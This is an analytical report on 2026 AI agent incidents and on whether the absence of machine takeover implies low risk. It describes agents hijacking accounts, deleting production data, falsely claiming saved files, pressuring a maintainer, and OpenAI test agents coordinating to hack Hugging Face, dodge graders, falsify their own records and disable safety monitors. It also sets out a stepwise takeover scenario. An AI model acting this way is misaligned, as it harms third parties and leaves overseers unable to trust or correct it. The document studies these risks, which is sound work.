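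The paper's main list of examples describes 26 distinct cases. About eight of them look like unauthorised goal pursuit, judged by whether the system tries another route when somebody blocks the first, though others might sort them differently. One agent lost its access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to go on posting. A second, restricted to making plans, started a separate agent that had permission to change the code. A third, while building a demonstration account, got past the limits of the free version by writing a paid subscription directly into the live database.

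In most of the remaining examples, the agent falsely reported that it had done some work, or broke an instruction for no visible purpose. In one, Claude twice confirmed that it had saved some files when it had not, and the user lost them. The researchers picked these 26 examples to illustrate striking behaviour, so the share of ordinary incidents in which an agent pursues a goal is probably lower than eight in 26. The typical incident is more likely a malfunction or a misunderstanding, though the evidence is too limited to give a percentage.

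In some cases the agent acted against someone else to benefit its user. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent that, without its user's knowledge, removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia so that the user could have a place. The agent later apologised but could not restore the stranger's position.

The incident that scored 8 also had a victim other than the user. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent then tried to pressure him into accepting the code by publishing a blog post that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Its owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

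Most of the greatest damage came from cases that look more like errors than scheming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a whole production system containing two and a half years of students' work. A Google agent asked to clear a cache of temporary files erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. A stranger persuaded an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund to send him money, and it sent about $270,000, far more than he had asked for. That case is closer to hijacking. The researchers accept that limited ability may explain such losses better than scheming does. The matplotlib agent's behaviour was much more clearly directed at a goal, but the damage was a hostile article about one programmer.

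## What have the AI laboratories' own agents done against instructions?

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, mostly to find out how OpenAI would score them on a test. OpenAI had not told them to, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This is the clearest known case of agents pursuing a goal without authorisation, and it was far larger than anything ordinary users have reported. Anthropic's agents have also broken into real systems, but in those cases people had connected a test to the internet by mistake.

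### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness, and no other method, to get a hidden piece of data called a flag, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, to measure their full ability.

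From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Each had its own sandbox, intended to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) attribute about 95% of the agents in the later attack to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

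Many of the tasks could not be done. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of them, the named weakness does not lead to the flag. OpenAI's technical report on the incident counts 198 tasks (22%) that no model has ever solved. The gap may mean that agents got the right answer to some impossible tasks by other methods, or that the estimate is too high. The unsolved tasks caused most of the trouble, making up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another once they had found a way to talk.

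### From a message board to Hugging Face

The agents found they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages that they all used. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used it to ask for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they did not submit it right away. They had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also read the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. Most of what they did over the next few days was an attempt to get past this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

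The effort was well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some groups tried to learn how the scorer worked, others tried to replace the test programs with easier ones, and others looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Agents developed rules for claiming a job and for vetoing another agent's plan, though they did not always follow them. A few agents ruined their own chances of passing to run an experiment for the rest, and one got permission to do so on condition that it would "accept permadeath".

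The agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of earlier attempts at the test. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day agents used these and flaws in the company's software to get into its servers. More than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after first getting in.

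The agents do not seem to have learned anything useful about the scorer. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not realise that the intruders were probably their own agents until 20 July, 12 days after the message board started, following an alert about odd activity on the company's research systems.

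There had been earlier signs. In May an agent in training left a note in the same software store, asking any other agent that had a certain file to upload it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, and before the end of May some had reached the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym test, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weakness the agents had been using and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents had a new message board running the next day.

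Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed the signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, and says its incident managers did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any day in July, and did so soon after it understood what was happening.

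### Did the agents know that they were out of bounds?

At the end of July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts the investigators later read, which include the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, contradict this. One agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that the hacking was part of the test.

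These agents wrote their reasoning before they acted, so it is better evidence than the later confessions of the Replit and PocketOS agents. Written reasoning can still omit other influences on the model. But when an agent writes that an action is not allowed and then takes it, it probably did not misunderstand its instructions.

A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen login details. During the break-in, a third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which one tried to.

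When the agents tried to conceal what they had done, they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, all of which looked like small tests. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of an attempt to deceive people, though they could not rule out that they had missed better attempts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its own graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record.

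The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted information about the scorer. They had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60%. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully. The disagreement is narrow, since most agents gave both reasons and were trying to cheat on either account.

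### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI looked for the cause in how it had trained the research model. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader rewards the successful attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in them. The grader can also reward cheating that looks like success, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

OpenAI reports that, while training the models involved, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during training, as did probing of the surrounding computer systems. It had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this training led to the habit of leaving notes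 elsewhere.

During the test, agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. So the incident had several causes, and the company could have removed some of them, especially the impossible tasks. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier. In its preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. If this result holds up, customers face a much smaller risk than the July test suggests, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

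### The limits of the inquiry

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions. These left out several that matter here, such as how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Almost all of their data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

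The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also too long for the investigators to read in full, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made several errors that nobody noticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

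METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by the investigators' estimate. Wijk and colleagues add in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. The office also mentioned nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, in ways that did not amount to hacking.

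These complaints concern how widespread the behaviour was and do less to weaken the account of the attack itself. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them, and estimate that the transcripts they have cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the main board that week.

### Which category does it belong in?

No person ordered the harm. OpenAI told the agents to break into particular test programs by a particular method, and Hugging Face had nothing to do with it. Many agents took orders on the message board, but only from other agents.

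Whether the agents followed their design is debatable. OpenAI had trained them to persist and to collaborate, and had rewarded some of their cheating without noticing. But it had also told them which method to use and that other methods would fail.

The agents clearly opposed OpenAI's limits in order to get a passing score. When one way of getting it was blocked, they tried others, often several at once. They did not depend on alternatives that someone had prepared for them, as the autopilot at Nagoya and the Morris worm did.

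The agents resisted correction only in part. They evaded automatic security checks that blocked them, and agents found a new way out of the sandbox within days of OpenAI closing the old one. But the investigators describe no attempt to stop people from shutting them down. When the stolen login details stopped working, one agent decided to wait for the service to recover, and another reported the failure to the board.

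The incident is therefore unauthorised goal pursuit, not a takeover. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. The case also counts against Arthur Samuel's claim that a machine can only put out what has been put into it, unless rewarding a behaviour in training counts as putting it in.

### Was it half way to a takeover?

Cotra, writing for herself, not METR, said that the incident felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In a typical case from that time, a single agent edited a test to make it pass or opened a file of answers. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted many of them.

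She expects that agents will probably be able, within about six months, to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company that the company cannot easily find. From there she imagines the following course:

1. The hidden agents disable the systems that would detect them.
2. They draw newer and more capable models into the operation.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the agents effectively run it and control the development of later ones.
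4. Governments and armed forces have meanwhile come to depend on the same systems, and the agents can seize power.

The best support for her view is how badly OpenAI did against agents that were barely hiding from people. The agents filled a shared system with tens of thousands of messages, yet the company needed 12 days and an announcement from the victim to work out what had happened. Agents that set out to deceive human investigators would be harder to find.

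Cotra's "50%" is an impression, though, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. The July agents had a huge advantage in numbers and hours of work, but their goal was a passing mark. They made no serious attempt to regain access to Hugging Face once they lost it, and the first step in her sequence requires agents that aim to persist. The main dispute is whether training will produce that aim, and another jump in skill would not settle it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, placed the summer's incidents at level 2 on a five-level scale. That does not really contradict her, since the levels rank incidents but don't measure the distance between them.

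According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell claimed at a conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure. He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well".

OpenAI's report supports much of this. On 19 July agents gained administrator control over a cluster of its research computers and obtained keys to several other internal systems. But these agents had not returned from elsewhere. The ones that got furthest ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left in the software store. OpenAI says that the episode did not affect its products or its customers' data, and that its staff found 22 administrator accounts created by agents and removed them within hours. "A large part of OpenAI" is therefore too strong. For some days, however, people at the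 company could not reliably constrain their own agents, which meets the UN panel's definition of loss of control.

A less alarming interpretation is that the agents were only pursuing their assigned task too hard. OpenAI calls their actions a by-product of trying to solve the test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune that the agent he had followed "wasn't trying to break things". This interpretation is right about the agents' objective, since nothing in the transcripts suggests that they wanted power or revenge.

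The fact that the agents were pursuing assigned tasks doesn't fully explain what they did. A student who breaks into the examiner's office to pass an exam is also pursuing an assigned task. The agents knew the limits and overrode them, and even OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Some agents also acted for reasons beyond their own tasks. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators sorted, 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and some gave up their own runs to do so. Most of those that gave up their runs seem to have thought that they had already failed, so they had little to lose. Their training in teamwork may explain the rest.

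Cotra and those who prefer the calmer reading agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether an ordinary objective is reassuring. It offers little reassurance, because an agent's goal is a poor guide to the damage it does. In July, about 700 agents attacked a company in order to pass a test.

### Tests that people had connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026. All of them took place during cybersecurity tests in which, according to Hindustan Times, the models were online by mistake:

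- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system and read a user's personal information, after its own attempts to abort had failed.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it backed off.

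The victims suffered much the same harm as Hugging Face, but the cause was different. An agent that attacks the wrong business because it resembles the right one is following its instructions in a place where nobody meant it to be. The malfunction is a missing safeguard, and a properly closed network would have prevented it. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 is even evidence against a machine turning on its operators, since the model was trying to stop. The research model's case is harder to classify, because accounts unrelated to its task can hardly have looked like the target.

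Tests run by people outside the laboratories can also affect systems outside the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes three events from October 2026 in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. During an evaluation of agents' alignment that involved a company called Trajectory Labs, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. They did not reach any private data.

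### Agents that had no hacking to do

ExploitGym might be to blame for the July attack, since a model ordered to break into one program may easily go on to another. That explanation does not fit several other cases.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model in training got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It was supposed to research public information about medicine. The portal holds no individual medical records, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. OpenAI informed the Australian agency 12 weeks later, on 10 September.

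Researchers at Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI oversight, found similar behaviour in the public logs of a web security service. An agent trying to get a photograph from a university library in New Mexico first made ordinary requests. When these failed, it probed the site for weaknesses seven times, also without success. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest clear activity to 6 March and links at least some of it to OpenAI. Their second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), describes two crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and the Canadian national archives. The researchers found no sign that agents in these records had obtained anything non-public, and the agents were mostly trying to force access to data that was already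 public.

The break-ins were therefore trivial, but they are useful evidence because nobody had asked for an attack and the agents turned to one when the normal route failed, as the agents at OpenAI did a few weeks later. The logs do not include these agents' reasoning, so it is unclear whether they recognised a limit or merely tried whatever might work.

The earliest case from a laboratory dates from December 2025. Hindustan Times reports that researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside computers. Nobody had authorised either. People who expect AI systems to gather resources often cite ROME, because mining uses computing power to earn money. The attempt alone does not show what the money was meant for, or whether the agent had any plan.

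In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI would also use social engineering, which means manipulating people to get a result. It recorded 19 such actions in 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike counts of incidents reported by users, this count comes with the total number of runs. If each action happened in a separate run, the rate was about one run in six, though a rate from this kind of test is weak evidence of what happens in everyday use.

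### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In September OpenAI began to publish regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. The first six included cases of models concealing mistakes and agents sharing files without permission. The company warned that the reports do not show how often its models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

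In October OpenAI disclosed that two agents had switched off or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI does not know whether the agents were following other instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. Only a tendency to avoid monitoring would be a step towards the hidden operation that Cotra fears. On 18 November OpenAI reported that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

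## Does the absence of a machine takeover so far show that one is unlikely?

The absence of a takeover so far is only limited evidence that one is unlikely. No machine is known to have gained lasting power over its operators, which is good evidence that the machines built so far were unlikely to do so. It is much weaker evidence about machines that could plan and carry out a takeover, because hardly any of the record comes from such machines.

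Written out in full, the argument from absence runs as follows:

1. Machines have run factories, power stations and networks for decades.
2. In all that time, none has taken over from its operators unprompted.
3. Future machines will resemble past ones in the respects that matter.
4. A machine takeover is therefore improbable.

The second premise fits every case so far. Robots have killed people who worked on them, and strangers have turned control systems against their owners, but none of those machines was trying to gain power. Most of the dispute is about the third premise and how small a probability counts as "improbable".

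### Who makes the argument, and on what grounds

Few people rely on the absence of takeovers alone. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, comes closest. In his 2017 Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, he pointed to the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". Few of those predictions concerned machines. He added that AI had developed slowly, and concluded that people had plenty of time to build in safeguards.

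Shermer also used arguments that do not depend on any record. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who thinks a disaster would require a chain of five events. People would have to build AI equal to a human, and the AI would have to fully understand how it works, make itself superintelligent and start to consume resources. People would then have to fail to shut it down. If each event has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. At 90% each, the chance is about 59%. The chain helps organise the question, but estimating the risk also requires the five probabilities.

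Other arguments rest on motives. Shermer cited the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of an aggressive male onto intelligence in general. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun based nearly their whole case on this point in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and that we tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors used intelligence to gain dominance. But female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun think AI systems have no drive to dominate, because they never went through natural selection, and will serve whatever goals people set for them.

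If Zador and LeCun are right, we should expect no takeovers. But their argument depends on a claim about motives, and it would have been equally strong when people switched on the first computer. If that claim is wrong, a long record without takeovers would not make the argument sound. The usual objection is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them without having any instinct to do so. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to pass a test did serious harm without any apparent wish to dominate, which supports part of this objection. But they made no known attempt to stop people from shutting them down, so the case doesn't support the claim that systems may seek freedom from interference.

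Forecasters who start from base rates (how often something has happened in similar cases) make a more cautious argument. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions). The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That is a narrower event than a takeover.

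After eight weeks of discussion, the median sceptic put the probability at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they were reluctant to give theoretical arguments much weight without real examples. Both reasons rest on the absence of past cases. The sceptics also saw too little evidence that an AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and they thought that killing everyone would be very hard. These reasons concern an AI's motives and the difficulty of the task. Some sceptics listed the speed of recent progress among the other side's best arguments, which counts against Shermer's point about slow development.

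The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. Both groups reasoned from the past but disagreed about which part of it resembles the arrival of advanced AI.

### What Laplace's rule gives

A clean record does not have to mean a probability of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases, known as the rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it will happen in the next trial is

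(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Companies first put computers in charge of industrial processes in the late 1950s, so the record covers about 70 years. With no takeovers in that time, the rule gives a probability of 1/72, or about 1.4%, that one will happen in the coming year.

That sounds reassuring, but the probability grows with the period we ask about. The chance of getting through the next year without a takeover is 71/72. If we do, the record is a year longer, and the chance for the year after is 72/73. Over the next 70 years we multiply 70 such fractions:

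71/72 × 72/73 × … × 140/141 = 71/141

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving about a 50% chance of no takeover and about a 50% chance of at least one. In general, after *n* trials without an event, the probability of at least one event in the next *m* trials is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). The rule therefore gives nearly even odds for a future period as long as the record, whatever that length is.

The result also depends on what we count as a trial. Changing from years to months makes almost no difference, because there are then more trials in the future as well as in the past. Choosing a different starting date or counting a different kind of thing can change it completely:

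| One trial is | Trials without a takeover | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since computers began to run industrial plants | 70 | 1.4% | 50% |
| A year since AI agents came into wide use | 2, say | 25% | 96% |
| A task that someone gives to an AI agent, if the number doubles every year | About as many as next year will bring | 50% | Nearly 100% |

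The figures in the lower rows are not credible, because they depend on the rule's hidden assumption that, before any evidence, every probability of a takeover is equally likely. That assumption implies a 50% chance of a takeover in the first trial, and a short record can do little to correct such a high starting estimate. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, halves the figure for next year to 0.7% and reduces the one for the next 70 years to 29%.

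We can check which levels of risk fit the record without choosing a starting assumption. If the risk had been 4.2% in each of the 70 years, there would have been only a 5% chance of no takeover, so we can be fairly confident the risk was lower. At 0.5% a year, the chance of no takeover would have been 70%. Yet if that risk continued, the probability of a takeover in the next 70 years would be about 30%, which few people would call unlikely.

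All of these calculations also assume that the risk is the same every year, which is the third premise in another form. In 1960 the risk was practically zero, because no computer could have run a country or stopped people from switching it off. We can learn little from a long run of such years about the risk in a year when machines have different abilities.

### How surprising is the record?

Laplace's rule uses only the number of years without a takeover. Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability given evidence, requires us to estimate how likely those years would be if machines were dangerous.

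Call the world risky if machines will sooner or later take over, and safe if they never will. Suppose that, before looking at the record, we think there is a 10% chance that our world is risky. In a safe world there is certain to have been no takeover so far. In a risky world the chance of this is some smaller number, *q*. After taking the record into account, the probability that our world is risky is

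0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

Suppose there are 1,000 worlds, of which 100 are risky and 900 are safe. If *q* is 0.95, 95 of the risky worlds and all 900 safe ones have had no takeover yet. Our world could be any of these 995, so the probability that it is risky is 95/995, or about 9.5%, only slightly below the original 10%. But if *q* is 0.2, only 20 of the risky worlds are still without a takeover, and the probability falls to 20/920, or about 2.2%.

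The choice of *q* therefore matters far more than the number of quiet years, and it depends on when we would expect a takeover if one were going to happen. Someone who thinks a takeover would require a system much more capable than any that exists today should set *q* close to 1. The concerned group in the forecasting study held roughly this view. Its median answer for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, so the group expected a quiet 2026. The sceptics' median answer was 2450.

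For this argument to lower the risk from 10% to 1%, *q* would have to be about 0.09, which means a risky world would have had a 91% chance of suffering a takeover by now. That is hard to defend given how little machines could do for most of the last 70 years, and people who think a takeover is far-fetched have even less reason to believe it.

Waiting longer may not settle the matter either. *The Extinction Tournament* (Scott Alexander, 2023) supposes that humanity is still alive in 2100 and asks who was right, those who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% or those who had put it at 0.4%. These were roughly the median forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters, respectively, in a 2022 tournament. If we considered the two forecasts equally credible beforehand, survival would change the odds only from 50:50 to about 49:51, because both groups thought survival was very likely.

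The record so far is much stronger evidence against confident predictions of disaster. If the forecast had been 90% instead of 3%, again starting from equal odds, survival would reduce its credibility from one half to about 9%. The argument from absence is therefore a good reply to anyone who predicted that machines would almost certainly have taken over by now, but a weak one to someone who expects a moderate risk several decades from now.

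### Are past machines the right comparison?

A reference class is the set of past cases from which we estimate the probability of a new one. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, because they share the same roads and habits. The third premise is that past machines are a suitable reference class for future ones.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no suitable reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. For car accidents, they suggest, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether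 anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since nothing has a single correct reference class.

They direct most of their criticism at high estimates. They point out that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to study it, and that a forecaster's track record cannot show whether he exaggerates very small risks. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one of them never gave a figure below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule to show reliably which of them was better.

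Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection also applies to low estimates. Someone who concludes from 70 years without a takeover that the risk is one in a thousand has also chosen a reference class, with no better grounds than someone who gives a high estimate. If the objection is right, the absence of a takeover so far doesn't support any particular number.

They do allow one exception, asteroid impacts. Nobody has seen a huge asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a large one should arrive. This works because a large asteroid is much the same kind of thing as a small one. The hundreds of small incidents that users of AI agents have reported don't support a similar estimate, because deleting the wrong files differs in kind from seizing a government, and a million cases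 of the first might never lead to the second. Nobody knows how often the small incidents happen, either.

A simpler objection to the third premise is that past machines could not have taken over, whatever their aims. Neither a factory robot nor the Slammer worm could have planned anything, so their failure to seize power is no evidence of what a machine able to do so would do. Such evidence would have to come from machines that had the means to take over and didn't use them, and nobody has identified any.

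I think this is the strongest objection, but sceptics fairly complain that if no machine ever counts as capable enough, even a very long period without trouble can't count as evidence of safety. People who raise the objection should therefore say in advance which capability they mean and when they would expect to see trouble.

Participants in the forecasting study considered how their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 would change if, by the end of 2030, a testing organisation concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant thought there was a 25% chance of such a finding, while the median sceptic said 1%. If there were no such finding, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25%, its level at the start of the study, to about 23%. If there were one, the median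 sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

This is a better way to learn from absence than counting years without a takeover, because both sides agreed beforehand on what to look for. The change in the concerned group's forecast is still small. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that 2100 is a long way off, and that the years before 2030 may not provide much of the information that would bring the two groups closer to agreement.

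### Would a capable system wait?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave another reason not to be reassured by the absence of a takeover so far. An AI system that wanted power but was still weak would gain nothing by revealing its aims, because people would shut it down or retrain it. If it understood this, it would cooperate until it was strong enough to win and only then act on those aims. Bostrom called this change in behavior the treacherous turn.

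A system that is waiting for a chance to take over behaves exactly like a safe one, so by Bayes' rule its good behaviour is no evidence either way. Bostrom also described how the record could mislead people. In his scenario, early AI systems cause accidents because they are incompetent, and the accidents become rarer as the systems improve. People conclude that smarter systems are safer, which is true only until a system is smart enough to wait for such a chance.

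One reply is that some hostile systems would strike too early. To choose the right time, a system would have to predict how millions of people would react, and some systems would get this wrong. Their attempts would fail, and people would then know about the danger.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 hostile systems each need ten years to prepare, but none of them knows this. They make independent estimates that are correct on average, with about two-thirds falling between eight and 12 years. The first attempt comes from the most overconfident system, which on average acts after only three and a half years. With ten systems, the first attempt comes after about seven years on average, and with three, after a little more than eight.

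If this is right, the absence of *failed* takeovers is more informative than the absence of successful ones. If many hostile and fairly capable systems existed, we should already have seen some clumsy attempts. Suppose the chance of seeing one by now, if such systems existed, was 50%. Seeing none would then reduce a 10% probability that they exist to about 5%. This reduction applies to today's systems, not to those that companies may build in ten years.

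The model depends heavily on the estimates being independent, and with AI systems they may not be. A company can run thousands of copies of a single AI model, and all the copies are likely to make the same mistake. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on the same model. A thousand copies might behave more like one system than like a thousand, and the first attempt might come much later. Systems could also improve so quickly that a capable one arrives before an early, overconfident one acts. And a cautious system might act only when almost certain of success, which would protect it from its own errors.

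A warning is also useful only if people act on it. They might dismiss a feeble takeover attempt as a software fault, as engineers at several plants did with problems that attackers had caused. Developers might train the next model until it stopped making visible attempts, without knowing whether the training had removed the aim or only made the attempts harder to detect. But people have sometimes reacted to a single accident by restricting a whole industry, as several countries did with nuclear power after Chernobyl.

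Participants in the forecasting study also disagreed about how to interpret warnings. Some of the concerned group said they would be *less* worried if a testing organisation found the dangerous abilities described above, because it would show that the tests worked. Others thought the same finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer than they had believed.

The treacherous turn is a good reason not to treat a capable system's good behaviour as proof of its aims. But it explains the absence of takeovers only if a capable system is already hiding its aims, and nobody has produced evidence of one. Most machines so far have been unable to take over, which is enough to explain why they haven't.

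### Can survivors trust their own record?

If a machine had killed everyone in 1995, nobody would be here to ask how often machines do that. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from the past therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy their observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have lived to observe. On this view, Shermer's zero percent success rate is weak evidence that a takeover is unlikely, since nobody could have reported a complete success.

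The worry resembles a problem with fishing nets. If a net's holes are six inches wide, we can't infer anything about how many small fish are in the pond from a catch that has none.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this comparison is misleading. He starts from an example in the earlier paper. Suppose that the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each period is one half, and that life has only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Among histories in which life survives, eruptions are rare, because the histories with many eruptions have mostly ended. The chance of an eruption in a period that life survives is

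(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

So survivors will typically find one eruption in every 11 periods, even though the true chance is one in two. The true chance is 5.5 times what they observe, so it seems they should multiply their estimate by 5.5.

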